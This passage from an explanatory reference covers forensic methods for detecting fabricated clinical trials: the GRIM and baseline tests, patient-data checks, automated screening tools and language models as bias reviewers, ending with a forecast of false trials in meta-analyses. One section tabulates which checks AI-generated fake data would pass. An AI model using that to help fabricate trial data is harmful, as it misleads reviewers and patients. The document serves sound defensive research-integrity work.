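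Brown and Heathers searched 260 articles from leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could check with the GRIM test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. They requested the data for 21 of the articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and two of the articles needed extensive corrections. A GRIM failure therefore usually indicates a real mistake, but since about half of the testable articles failed, most failures reflect carelessness rather than fabrication.

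Impossible averages are more incriminating if entering them into an online calculator gives exactly the reported test statistics. Authors normally calculate these statistics from unrounded data, so a reader who recalculates them from the rounded averages will get slightly different answers. An exact match from impossible averages means somebody may have produced the statistics with such a calculator and never had any data.

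### When GRIM gives a false alarm

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists several mistakes that can lead critics to accuse an honest author. The most serious is applying the test to data that researchers did not record in whole numbers. Many critics assume that ages are in whole years, but a trial team may have calculated fractional ages from dates of birth.

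Composite scores can also make a possible average look impossible. A critic found impossible averages in studies of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal, but the critic had assumed that each man gave one rating per smell. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, so the critic should have divided by two or three times the number of men. Some of the averages were possible when checked that way.

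Missing patient data also changes the divisor, and dropping a final zero can change whether an average is possible. An average of 3.4 from 16 patients is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place, but not if it was 3.40 to two decimal places.

Whether a paper passes the GRIM test can depend on the rounding rule. In a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, 40 patients in each group filled in a whole-number scale, and the paper reported averages of 5.67 and 5.77. A total of 227 gives an average of exactly 5.675, which conventional rounding turns into 5.68. The 2026 article counts both averages as borderline failures. Brown and Heathers would have passed them, because they let a final 5 round either way. The journal later retracted the paper after concerns about its data and p-values, but the borderline GRIM result alone would not have justified excluding the trial.

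### Groups that are too alike or too different

Carlisle's test uses the table near the start of most trial reports that compares the groups before treatment. Random allocation produces groups that differ a little, and probability theory predicts by how much. People who invent data often make the groups too similar because they underestimate how much groups differ by chance, though some make them too different.

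In trials that randomly assign patients to two groups of 50, where ages have a standard deviation of 10 years, the average ages will differ by 3.9 years or more in one trial in 20 by chance (a p-value of 0.05 or less). They will be within about three months of each other in one trial in ten (a p-value above 0.9). Across many genuine trials, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A close match on one variable means little, so the test combines all of them. If a trial reports ten unrelated variables, each with a p-value of 0.8, each match alone would happen by chance one time in five. Only about one properly randomised trial in 250 would produce a combined result that extreme.

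The test helped to expose Fujii, the anaesthetist behind the granisetron trials, because Carlisle could apply it to 168 trials at once. Reviewers usually have to judge one trial at a time, which makes honest explanations harder to rule out.

*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) is the best evidence of how ordinary trials score. Klang and Olsson applied the test to 568 trials from all fields of medicine that PubMed indexed over 18 days in February 2022. They called a trial extreme if its combined result fell in the lowest or highest 5% of the scale, so chance alone should make 10% of trials extreme.

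| Result | Expected by chance | Observed | Observed after allowing for mislabelled standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups too alike | 5% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Groups too different | 5% | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Either | 10% | 26.2% | 20.6% |

Klang and Olsson conclude that many trials have problems with randomisation. They may be right, but honest errors and weaknesses in the test explain some of the excess, and perhaps most of it.

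### Why honest trials fail the baseline test

Authors often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, which is much smaller. If a paper labels a standard error as a standard deviation, an ordinary difference between the groups looks very large. The opposite mistake makes the groups look too alike. Klang and Olsson found that such confusion could account for 32 of their 149 extreme trials.

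Rounding also distorts the test. If the average ages in two groups are 68.3 and 67.6 and the paper prints both as 68, a reader will calculate a p-value of 1, which looks like a perfect match. Bolland, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Rounding, but not randomisation method, non-normality, or correlation, affected baseline p-value distributions*, found that p-values calculated from rounded figures were not evenly spread across 13 of their own genuine trials. They recommend comparing suspect trials with the pattern that rounding produces in genuine ones. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* does this with a reference pattern from a large number of genuine trials.

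Correlated variables are more contentious. Heavy patients tend to have high blood pressure, so a chance difference in weight tends to come with a difference in blood pressure. If the ten variables in the example above were all versions of the same measurement, the probability of the result would be one in five instead of one in 250.

Bolland had earlier led a similar analysis of 33 trials by one research group, whose lead researcher later admitted fraud. *Correlation among baseline variables yields non-uniformity of p-values* (2017) argues that the analysis ignored correlation without justification, though it doesn't dispute the fraud. Bolland and colleagues replied with simulations in which the p-values stayed evenly spread even as the correlations grew stronger. Both sides can be right, because correlation barely changes the average pattern across many trials but makes a single trial more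 likely to land at one extreme. Correlation therefore matters most to a reviewer judging one trial.

The share of trials that Klang and Olsson classed as extreme fell from 26.2% to 22.9% when they assumed a correlation of 0.2 between all the variables in a trial, and to 9.2%, about what chance would produce, when they assumed 0.8. The lower correlation is more realistic, since 77% of the correlations in Bolland's 13 trials lay between −0.2 and 0.2. But a trial that lists several subscales of one questionnaire could have much stronger correlations.

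The excess of trials whose groups were too alike is the one most relevant to data invented by hand. It came to about 17 of 568 trials, or eight after allowing for mislabelled standard errors. If 10% of the 568 were false, the test would have caught at most 17 of the 57 false trials (30%) this way, and the same threshold would have flagged about 28 honest ones. Some fakes will have groups that are too different, but they are hard to separate from the many trials where honest errors have the same effect.

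Passing the test also proves little. A researcher who enrols and randomises real patients and then alters their outcomes will have a normal baseline table. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* criticises a team that tested 167 trials from spine journals and told readers they could generally assume such trials were genuine. It argues that only an investigation can establish fraud or rule it out.

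The most sensible use of the test is to decide whose data to ask for. According to the Open University, the journal *Anaesthesia* runs it on every trial it receives, flags more than one in 40 and asks their authors for the original patient data.

### What the patient data can reveal

Carlisle found far more false data when he had spreadsheets, and several teams have since tried to standardize that kind of inspection. The most developed result is the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool. Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool*, found 120 existing checks, of which 48 needed patient data and another 18 worked better with it. The final tool has 18 checks on the patient data and 13 on the published report.

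The manual for *integrity*, free software that runs many of these checks, demonstrates them on records of 120 premature babies from research on when to clamp the umbilical cord. The programmers altered the data for the demonstration, so the faults don't indicate problems with the original research.

**Repeated rows.** Two of the babies matched on sex, birthweight (1,568 grams), length of pregnancy and mother's age. With 120 babies there are 7,140 possible pairs, and judging by the spread of each measurement, the chance of at least one such match is roughly 1 in 40. Twins would make a match more likely. One match is weak evidence, but 20 matching rows in the same order would almost certainly mean copying. Fabricators sometimes change a few cells to hide the copying, so the manual suggests looking for rare values that recur at regular intervals, such as every 11 rows.

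**Last digits.** If midwives weigh babies to the nearest gram, each final digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often. People who make up numbers tend to favour some digits, so an uneven spread can be a sign of fabrication. The check only works on precise measurements, because weights rounded to the nearest ten grams all end in zero.

Two babies had randomisation dates up to 11 days after enrolment had officially ended. The software also flagged 25 of the 120 babies because they were randomised at a weekend. Weekend dates would be alarming in a trial of planned surgery, but premature babies are born on any day of the week, and about 34 of the 120 would fall at a weekend by chance. The reviewer therefore has to know which checks suit the trial.

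Babies born later are usually heavier, but the altered data showed no clear correlation between birthweight and length of pregnancy. A person who makes up data one column at a time will often miss such correlations.

**Order of allocation.** The software sorts patients by date and counts the runs of consecutive patients assigned to the same group. Someone who invents a random sequence usually switches between groups too often, which produces too many runs. Here the software found 59 runs, almost exactly the expected number.

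Other checks take more work, because reviewers have to compare the spreadsheet with the published tables by hand and write rules for each trial, for example that no patient can leave hospital before being admitted.

### How well the data checks have done

To test the tool's accuracy, Hunter and colleagues gave a reviewer 13 datasets in random order, without naming the authors, journals or countries. Journal editors had supplied five with known problems, and the other eight came from publications and public archives. The reviewer rejected all five problem datasets and accepted the other eight.

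The tool classified all 13 datasets correctly, but the sample is very small. The 95% interval is 48% to 100% for the share of problem datasets it catches and 63% to 100% for the share of sound datasets it passes. The five problem datasets were fakes or failures that editors had already noticed, so they were probably easier than average to catch. Hunter and colleagues add that some of the eight supposedly sound trials might be untrustworthy.

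They also piloted the tool on two meta-analyses of treatments for newborn babies. They found at least one possible problem in 57 of the 73 trials that supplied patient data (78%), but most were minor errors that the researchers could resolve, and only three trials were excluded. A reviewer who ran the software and judged trials by the number of flags, without contacting anyone, would therefore reject many genuine trials.

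The Cochrane methods group for this kind of work lists further validation of the tool as a future task. The group behind INSPECT-SR is also planning an extension for patient data, INSPECT-IPD. It started from a list of 41 candidate checks in Cochrane training slides, including a search for repeated sequences of baseline values. Wilkinson and colleagues describe it as still in development, and there seem to be no published results on its accuracy.

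### Which checks current AI data would pass

Many of these tests detect patterns that people leave when they type numbers by hand, but an AI model that can write and run code can generate data without those patterns.

| Check | Why hand-made data fail | Whether a current model can avoid the fault |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM and GRIMMER | Somebody typed in the averages | Yes, by calculating them from an invented dataset |
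| Carlisle's baseline test | The groups are too alike | Yes, by allocating patients at random |
| Repeated rows | Somebody copied and pasted | Yes |
| Last digits | People favour certain digits | Yes, but it must also imitate how staff round |
| Dates | Operations at weekends, visits out of order | Yes for general rules, no for one hospital's actual schedule |
| Correlations | Somebody filled in each column separately | Yes for well-known pairs, harder for dozens of variables over many visits |
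| Recruitment | The hospital has too few patients | Only by claiming a smaller trial |
| Hospital records | No such patients exist | No |

The arithmetic tests still have some value. A careless fabricator may ask a chatbot for a results table with no dataset behind it, and that table may contain impossible averages. GRIM checks for these in a few minutes, so it is worth running, but a table that passes is no evidence that a trial took place.

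Checking the correlations between variables is the most promising purely statistical test. A real dataset contains hundreds of these relationships, and nobody has described some of them, so a model fabricating data has no description of those to draw on. Reviewers can use this test only if they have genuine data from similar patients. A fabricator who has a genuine dataset could also copy its correlations.

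Dates in the patient data are useful when reviewers can compare them with records outside the dataset. A model can generate dates that avoid Sundays, but it has no information about when the operating theatre closed for repairs or the only scanner broke down, unless a fabricator who works there remembers and supplies it. Reviewers can also compare dates with delivery records for the trial drug and logs from laboratory machines.

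A reasonable estimate is that data checks catch 50% to 90% of false trials that people made by hand, with 75% as a working figure. The low end is close to the lower limit from the validation test. They more realistically catch about a third of trials faked with current AI models. Forensic checks already missed a third of the refined datasets that Taloni and colleagues made with a much older model. These estimates apply only to trials whose data the reviewers obtain.

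### Requiring data before pooling

Hunter and colleagues cite experts who argue that reviewers can no longer trust published summaries and should examine the patient data for every trial before pooling it. Such a rule would exclude most of the existing literature. Hunter's team obtained data for 73 of 116 trials (63%). In the fertility review *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, most trials came without patient data. Brown and Heathers received nine of the 21 datasets they requested.

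Most review teams therefore compromise. *Misoprostol Versus Oxytocin for the Prevention of Postpartum Haemorrhage* counted a trial as trustworthy if its patient data passed the checks or, where there were no data, if it was rated low-risk on the TRACT checklist. *Methods of cervical ripening in induction of labour* is the plan for a large review that will similarly apply TRACT, and take the figures from the published tables, when a trial's authors decline to share patient data.

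An example shows the drawbacks of each policy. Suppose there are 90 honest trials and 10 false ones, and authors share data for 40 of the honest trials and 2 of the false ones. Assume that data checks catch both of these false trials and pass all 40 honest ones, and that a checklist catches 30% of false trials, the working figure from the previous section, and wrongly rejects 20% of honest ones.

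| Policy | Honest trials pooled | False trials pooled |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 90 | 10 |
| Check data where authors share them, keep the rest | 90 | 8 |
| As above, with a checklist for the rest | 80 | 5 or 6 |
| Pool only trials whose data pass | 40 | 0 |

The strictest policy removes all the false trials, but it also discards more than half of the honest ones. If the trials were the same size, the confidence interval would become about 50% wider. The remaining trials might also be unrepresentative, for instance if companies share data less readily than universities.

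That policy works in the example because few fabricators supply data, but more may do so in future. If all ten used a model to produce a spreadsheet and the checks caught a third of them, reviewers would pool about seven false trials with the 40 honest ones. The pool would then be 15% false, compared with 10% if the reviewers had checked nothing. Requiring data can make a review worse when fabricators find it easier to comply than honest researchers do. Honest researchers running new trials could prepare their data for sharing from the start, so the rule makes more sense for future trials than for old ones.

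Hunter and colleagues excluded 21% of the trials without patient data and 4% of those with it. Researchers with something to hide may not share their data, but the comparison is partly circular because a lack of communication was one of the reasons for exclusion.

### Privacy and original records

Patient data are confidential, so sharing them safely takes effort. The fertility reviewers signed an access agreement with each data provider and transferred the data through a certified platform. They received no identifying details, and they also asked for documents such as the protocol and the ethics approval. The labour induction reviewers plan to use encrypted files and password-protected storage. Each agreement takes time, and some hospitals may refuse because patients never consented to sharing.

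Removing identifying details also removes some of the best evidence of fabrication. Mismatched names, wrongly calculated ages and weekend visits accounted for about a third of the warning signs in the unrefined datasets that Taloni and colleagues created. Reviewers would miss all of them if the hospital removed names, dates of birth and visit dates.

Original records, such as signed consent forms and laboratory logs, would be much harder to fake than a spreadsheet, especially if they came straight from the hospital. But they identify patients, and reviewers have no right to see them. In the pilot of INSPECT-SR, which covered 95 trials, assessors could not check 98% of the trials against patients' case records.

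A hospital could still help by disclosing much less. It could confirm how many patients it enrolled, between which dates, and whether the patient numbers in the spreadsheet match its own files. A reviewer would learn nothing private, and a fabricator would need an accomplice in the records office. No review group seems to require this yet, and the check would fail wherever a hospital protects its own staff or has destroyed its files.

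## Automated screening of thousands of papers

Two reviewers using a checklist need about an hour and a half between them to check a trial, so nobody can check every published trial. Software can process a paper in seconds, and publishers increasingly use it to decide which papers a person should check. Developers built most of these tools to catch paper-mill articles, copied images or invented references, and hardly anyone has tested them on randomised trials.

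### Why so many flags are wrong

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a journal runs it on 1,000 papers, 100 of them fake. The tool flags 90 of the fakes and also 90 of the 900 genuine papers, so half of its flags are right. If only 20 of the 1,000 papers are fake, it flags 18 fakes and 98 genuine papers, and about 16% of its flags are right. The general formula, where p is the share of papers that are fake, is

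share of flags that are right = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

| Share of papers that are fake | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99% | Sensitivity 30%, specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69% | 96% | 88% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 77% |
| 2% | 16% | 65% | 38% |

Specificity matters most when fakes are rare. The tool in the last column misses most fakes, but an editor can trust its flags more than those of the tool in the first column.

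Unreliable flags can still save time. Checking all 1,000 papers by hand would take about 1,500 person-hours, while checking only the 180 that the first tool flags would take about 270 and still include 90 of the 100 fakes. But a journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would also reject 90 genuine ones.

A second, equally accurate tool would help if its errors were independent of the first tool's. Both tools would then flag the same 81 fakes and nine genuine papers, so 90% of the papers flagged by both would be fake. Real tools' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a genuine paper written in stiff, formulaic English may trigger several tools.

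### Text classifiers

The classifier that flagged about a tenth of cancer papers splits each title and abstract into sentences, scores how closely each sentence resembles those in retracted paper-mill articles, and averages the scores. When Scancar and colleagues ran it on 873 papers that other researchers had reported for wrong cell lines or gene sequences, it flagged 72% of them, even though it had no information about those errors. Three journals from one large publisher now use it on cancer submissions. Editors make every decision themselves, and they don't tell authors about a flag, so that mills can't learn which wording to change.

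A version for trials would be hard to train. Scancar and colleagues used 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles, but Xu and colleagues found only 1,330 retracted trials of any kind, about 170 of them tagged as paper-mill work. The other retracted trials mostly come from people who did not share a template.

A classifier does much worse when papers don't share templates. *Predicting retracted research* tested several methods of telling retracted papers from others, and the best scored 68%. About half the papers were retracted, so guessing would score 50%. The analysis excluded the commercial language models because they labelled every paper as not retracted, possibly due to safety restrictions. If a tool had a sensitivity and specificity of 68% and a tenth of trials were false, only about one flag in five would be right.

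### A detector for invented tables

TAB-AUDIT, a detector that Huang and colleagues built in 2026, examines a paper's numbers instead of its prose. A small language model calculates how predictable a table's headings and row labels are, then does the same for its digits. In AI-fabricated tables, the headings tend to look normal while the digits are unusual for that kind of table. The detector also checks for columns that are too neatly sorted, values that repeat too often, and numbers that lack the simple arithmetic relations common in real results.

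The team set the detector's threshold so that it would flag about 5% of genuine papers. It caught 93% of the fake papers written by GPT-4o, the model whose fakes it was trained on, but only 22% of those written by the newer GPT-5.2. If a tenth of papers were fake, about two-thirds of the papers it flagged would be fake if GPT-4o had written the fakes, and under a third if GPT-5.2 had.

All the papers in the test came from research on language processing, so the results may not carry over to clinical trials. The model also made up the numbers in the fake papers directly, and tables calculated from an invented spreadsheet would be harder to catch. The detector takes the median score across all of a paper's tables, so one altered table among several real ones could easily go undetected.

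### What publishers pool

A paper mill can send the same manuscript to several journals at once, and no single publisher would notice. The STM Integrity Hub, which a trade association of academic publishers launched in 2022, exists partly to catch these duplicates by comparing manuscripts across participating journals and publishers. In early 2024 its duplicate check covered about 20,000 manuscripts a month from 12 publishers, and just over 1% were duplicates, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024).

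The Hub also runs 15 tools, including outside products. STM (2025) reports that publishers screen 125,000 papers a month through it and intercept about 1,000 for suspected paper-mill activity. AIP Publishing notes that the 1,000 is an estimate by the participating publishers. Nobody has published the Hub's sensitivity or specificity.

Those figures do allow a rough upper limit on the share of paper-mill submissions the Hub catches. The publishers intercept 0.8% of the papers they screen, and Scancar and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 46% of the papers submitted to a journal come from mills. If the share is 2%, the Hub would catch at most 40% of mill papers, and if it is 10%, at most 8%. An intercepted paper can still be published in a journal outside the Hub.

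At this scale, a tool with 90% specificity would wrongly flag more than 12,000 genuine papers a month, so publishers need many people to check the results. STM (2026) says that some publishers now have research integrity teams of more than 100 staff and that humans remain central to the work. By January 2026 the Hub had 49 member organisations.

### Copied images and invented references

Image detectors reduce each picture to a kind of fingerprint, then look for matches within the paper and in a database of published images. They find more duplicates than people do by eye. In 2016 the image specialist Elisabeth Bik, checking by eye, found inappropriate duplicates in about 4% of biomedical papers. The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024) reports that another investigator, Sholto David, found them in 16% using the software Imagetwin. The two samples were different,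 so the difference doesn't measure exactly how much the software adds.

Image-screening tools work best on photographs of cells and gels, which trial reports rarely contain. Proofig's *Image Integrity Moves Beyond the Life Sciences*, a vendor's announcement, says that its detector now also covers graphs and charts and compares figures with more than 155 million others. That could catch a trial that reuses a survival curve, but not one whose curve was drawn from newly invented data, because the curve would have no match. Bik, who now uses these tools, worries that generative AI can produce photos and datasets "that look absolutely convincing", according to Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers*.

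Automatic reference checking has the best evidence of all these methods. In the audit of biomedical papers by Topaz's team, software used each reference's identifier to fetch the record from PubMed or Crossref, a registry of publications, and compared the two titles. It then filtered the mismatches and searched for the remaining titles in four databases. According to CIDRAP, the team counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four contained it. A real paper with the wrong identifier counted as an error.

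About one reference in 24,000 was fake, so an ordinary detector would have produced almost nothing but false alarms. Of the references this detector flagged, 91% were fake, and it wrongly flagged only about 360 of 97.1 million, or one in 270,000. It produced so few false alarms because it checked whether each cited paper existed, which is a yes-or-no question, rather than judging how suspicious the wording was.

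The check is of little use for finding false trials, however. In early 2026, one paper in 277 contained an invented reference. Even if trials had them at the same rate and every affected trial were false, the check would find fewer than 4% of false trials, assuming the working figure of one false trial in ten. A fabricator can also run the same search before submitting and remove any invented references.

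### Retractions and authors' records

Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote compare a user's library with the Retraction Watch database and mark any paper that a journal has retracted. This takes the reviewer no extra work, but even perfect use would prevent only about 2% of uses of false trials, because journals retract so few of them.

Review teams should not rely on a chatbot to identify retracted papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three models one question about each of 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. These models are old, but looking up a paper in a retraction database is free and doesn't depend on which model a team uses.

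Software can also screen papers by author. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* used a short program to list researchers with 24 or more retractions, then searched 9,323 Cochrane reviews for their studies. It found them in 81 reviews, and 32 of those had pooled at least one. An author search would have flagged Boldt's seven early trials of hydroxyethyl starch, which no journal had retracted. Such a search misses first offenders and can confuse people who share a name, so a reviewer has to confirm each match.

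### Matching trials to registries

In principle, software could read a trial's registration number, fetch the registry entry, and compare its dates, planned number of patients and main outcome with those in the published report. The pairs of reviewers in the study by Weibel and colleagues often disagreed about registration, so a program that applied the same rule every time would be an improvement.

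No one seems to have published a test of whether such a program can find false trials. The nearest evidence comes from *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models in spring 2025. The models identified registration numbers correctly but failed to fetch the public protocols, even when asked. The researchers used ordinary chat windows with no extra features, and a current agent with web access could probably fetch them.

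Checking for registration is a poor way to tell false trials from honest ones. About 81% of retracted trials were unregistered, but 56% of the 95 ordinary trials in the INSPECT-SR pilot also failed, or may have failed, the check for advance registration. If those rates applied to 1,000 trials with 100 false ones, screening by registration would flag 81 false trials and about 500 honest ones, so 14% of the flagged trials would be false.

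Excluding trials on these grounds also shrinks the evidence base. When Weibel and colleagues kept only the trials that passed their whole assessment, the median number of trials per meta-analysis fell by 60%, and registration was the main reason for exclusion. The confidence intervals often widened, but the direction of the result rarely changed. They received 35 replies to 165 queries to authors, so correspondence did little to get honest trials reinstated. Registry matching would be more useful for finding mismatches, such as a trial that reports 400 patients after planning for 100, than for excluding every trial registered late.

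### Language models as checklist reviewers

Language models seem well suited to filling in trustworthiness checklists because they can read a whole trial report and answer a list of questions about it. But no published study seems to have tested one on INSPECT-SR, TRACT or any similar checklist. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from the older task of rating risk of bias.

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three experienced reviewers on 40 trials. The model took 1.9 minutes per trial, while the reviewers took 31.5. Its overall ratings matched Cochrane's for 57.5% of the trials in one half of the sample and 70% in the other. Cochrane had rated every trial in that second half as high risk, so a tool that always answered "high risk" would have scored 100%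 in that half.

Nyrhi and colleagues used a larger sample of 200 trials and measured agreement with published human ratings using kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With RoB 2, the four models scored 0.06 to 0.13, and 31% to 50% of their high-risk ratings matched the human ones. Trained people reach only 0.15 to 0.20 with the same tool, so part of the problem is that the human ratings are inconsistent. The models did better with Cochrane's older, simpler tool, scoring 0.27 to 0.39.

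When the models erred, they mostly overestimated the risk of bias. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT o3 rated 34% of 50 trials as high risk, a larger share than the human reviewers did, and rated only 47% of the low-risk trials as low risk. The paper concluded that ChatGPT o3 should not be the sole assessor.

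In the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, ChatGPT o3 identified high-risk trials with a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 78%. If it detected false trials equally well, and a tenth of trials were false, 22% of the trials it flagged would be false.

Models are also better at confirming what a report contains than at identifying what it omits. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check trial reports against CONSORT, the standard list of what such reports should include. Most models were accurate on items that a report had covered properly, but scores rarely exceeded 0.4 out of 1 on items that it had not. This is worrying for trustworthiness checks because reports of false trials often describe perfect methods, and the clues lie in what is missing or implausible.

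Agreement also depends on the question. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, refined the instructions automatically and tested them on 100 trials. With GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, kappa was 0.60 for how a trial generated its random sequence, which a report usually states in one sentence. With a pair of smaller open models, kappa was about zero for selective reporting, which a reader can judge only by comparing the report with the trial's plan.

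Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, trained a model on 4,321 earlier risk-of-bias ratings and tested it on 161 judgements from 24 trials. The model was right about 73% of the time, only a little better than the 68% it would have scored by always answering "low risk". Two clinicians then checked its answers, which raised accuracy to 82% and 84.5%. Neither clinician changed a right answer to a wrong one. But they had to pick out the relevant passage for the model each time, so it saves less work than its speed suggests.

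Nearly all of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much more capable and can run code, search registries and recalculate tables, which would help with several INSPECT-SR questions. They should do better, but nobody can say how much until someone tests them on trials already known to be false or genuine. A review team could reasonably use a model to collect the evidence for each question and leave the rating to people.

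### Rules that need no detector

Some publishers avoid the detection problem by refusing a whole type of paper. Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, now requires papers that only analyse public datasets to add new experimental validation or data from the authors' own institution. *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a MedPage Today article, reports that Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in a year because they were simple queries of public data, including over 3,000 based on NHANES.

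An editor can apply this rule without deciding whether a paper is fake, so it works whatever share of papers is fake. It will also exclude some sound work, and rejected authors can submit elsewhere. It may push some authors from real public data to invented private data, since others can check a public dataset more easily than a hospital's own records.

The rule doesn't apply to randomised trials, which don't use public datasets. The nearest equivalent for trials is *Anaesthesia*'s requirement to submit patient data, but a model can now invent that data.

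### Which methods scale

The table lists the methods from cheapest to most expensive. The costs exclude the time a person spends on each flag, which is usually the larger expense.

| Method | Cost per trial | What it catches, and when | How easily a faker adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction alert | Seconds | Nearly all retracted trials, but only after retraction | No need, since few false trials are retracted |
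| Reference check | Seconds | Careless AI use, before publication or pooling | Very easily, by running the same search |
| Duplicate-submission check | Seconds | Manuscripts at several journals at once, before publication | Easily, by using one journal at a time |
| Text classifier | Seconds | Paper-mill templates, before publication or pooling; untested on trials | Easily, by having a model write new text |
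| Image detector | Seconds | Reused figures, before publication or pooling | Easily, by drawing new figures |
| Table detector | Seconds to minutes | Tables from AI models it was trained on; untested on trials | Easily, by using a newer model |
| Author search | Minutes | Known offenders' trials, before publication or pooling, even if never retracted | Hard for anyone with a record |
| Registry matching | Minutes | Late registration and changed plans, before publication or pooling | With patience, by registering early |
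| Language model with a checklist | About 2 minutes, plus human checking | Unknown | Unknown |
| Two people with a checklist | About 1.5 person-hours | 10–60% of false trials, before pooling | Partly, by writing a better report |

Before publication, shared publisher systems have the widest reach, because only publishers can see submissions. Before pooling, an author search is the most efficient check because it takes only a few minutes, though it finds few trials. A checklist finds the most. The methods that take the least effort are mostly the easiest to evade, since they examine text and figures that a model can rewrite with almost no effort. Authors' records and registration dates are harder to change.

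Experts quoted by 康 warn that authors accused of fraud can now use AI to write long rebuttals, which would slow each investigation even if software had found the paper instantly.

### The catch rate

The forecast's catch rate should count only the false trials that review teams remove after publication, because the supply estimates come from published trials and already reflect journal screening. A trial that one team excludes is still available to every other team, so the rate applies to each use of a false trial in a review.

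A team that ran every check would still miss most false trials. Suppose the team obtains patient data for one false trial in five, as in the example of 100 trials in the previous section. If people made the fakes by hand, data checks catch 75% of the trials with patient data and a checklist catches 30% of the others, for a total of 39%. For trials faked with current AI, the lower rates of one-third and 15% give a total of 19%.

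The larger uncertainty is how many teams will run the checks, and there seems to be no survey of this.

| Case | Share of reviews that run the checks | Uses prevented, hand-made fakes | Uses prevented, AI-made fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% (Cochrane only) | 2% | 1% |
| Middle | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 75% | 29% | 14% |

The low case is close to current policy. The middle case assumes that Cochrane's endorsement of INSPECT-SR leads many other journals and teams to follow. The high case requires software that makes the checks easy enough for most teams without making them less accurate. The risk-of-bias studies give little reason to expect that soon. Retraction alerts would add at most about two percentage points to any case.

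A defensible range is therefore 1% to 30%. The working figure is 10% for the false trials now reaching reviews, most of which date from around 2024 and were probably made largely by hand, and 5% for trials faked with current AI tools. These are averages across all reviews. For a team that plans to run every check itself, 40% and 20% are better figures.

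## Building the forecast

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how many false trials will enter meta-analyses. The closest is a remark by Richardson and colleagues projecting that suspected paper-mill articles will soon outnumber the articles that attract comments on PubPeer. It covers all kinds of papers and doesn't follow them after publication. Xu and colleagues followed trials into reviews and guidelines, but only trials that journals had already retracted.

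The forecast below is this reference's own illustration of how the estimates combine and which of them matter most. Several inputs are guesses, so quoting the totals as measurements would be misleading.

### The formula

Reviewers pool trials of many ages in any one year, so the forecast adds up the contributions of each publication year:

false trials newly pooled in a year = sum over past years of (supply × inclusion rate × share first pooled after that lag × (1 − catch rate))

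**Supply** is the number of trials that journals publish in a year multiplied by the share of them that are false. *Trialstreamer* (Marshall, Nye and colleagues, 2020) describes a database whose software searches PubMed for new reports of randomised trials. The software found 142 a day in early 2020, or about 52,000 a year. A later web guide to the database, also titled *Trialstreamer*, gives a total for April 2023 that implies the same yearly rate. One trial often produces several reports, so 30,000 trials a year is a reasonable working figure, with a range of 10,000 to 50,000.

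If 10% of these trials are false, journals publish 3,000 false ones a year. The earlier rough figure of 1,000 fits PubMed's much lower count of trials. If 3,000 is right, journals probably retract closer to 2% of false trials than 5%.

**The inclusion rate** is 35%, with a range of 25% to 50%. Fabricators usually report that the treatment works, which pushes the rate up. In *The timing and frequency of trial inclusion in systematic reviews*, diabetes trials with positive conclusions appeared in reviews 1.89 times as often as the others. But reviewers also used large and company-funded trials more often, and most known false trials are neither, which pushes the rate down.

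**The share first pooled after each lag** spreads the included trials over time. The following shares are an assumption, chosen so that about half of the trials have reached a review after two years:

| Years after publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share first pooled | 10% | 20% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The long tail allows for reviews that go years without an update. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* looked at 60 reviews that gained new trials when updated. A year after publication, the old versions covered a median of 90% of the available participants. By the time the reviewers searched again, that figure had fallen to 74%, leaving many trials to be added at once.

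**The catch rate** is 10% for fakes made by hand and 5% for those made with current AI tools. The formula slightly overstates how well screening works because it removes a trial permanently once one team catches it, although other teams could still pool it.

Suppose journals publish 3,000 false trials in 2026 and the number doubles every five years. They would then have published about 2,270 in 2024. About 800 of those (35%) would eventually come up for pooling, a quarter of them in 2026. With a 10% catch rate, about 180 would get through. Adding trials published in other years brings the total for 2026 to about 670.

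### Why the growth has to slow

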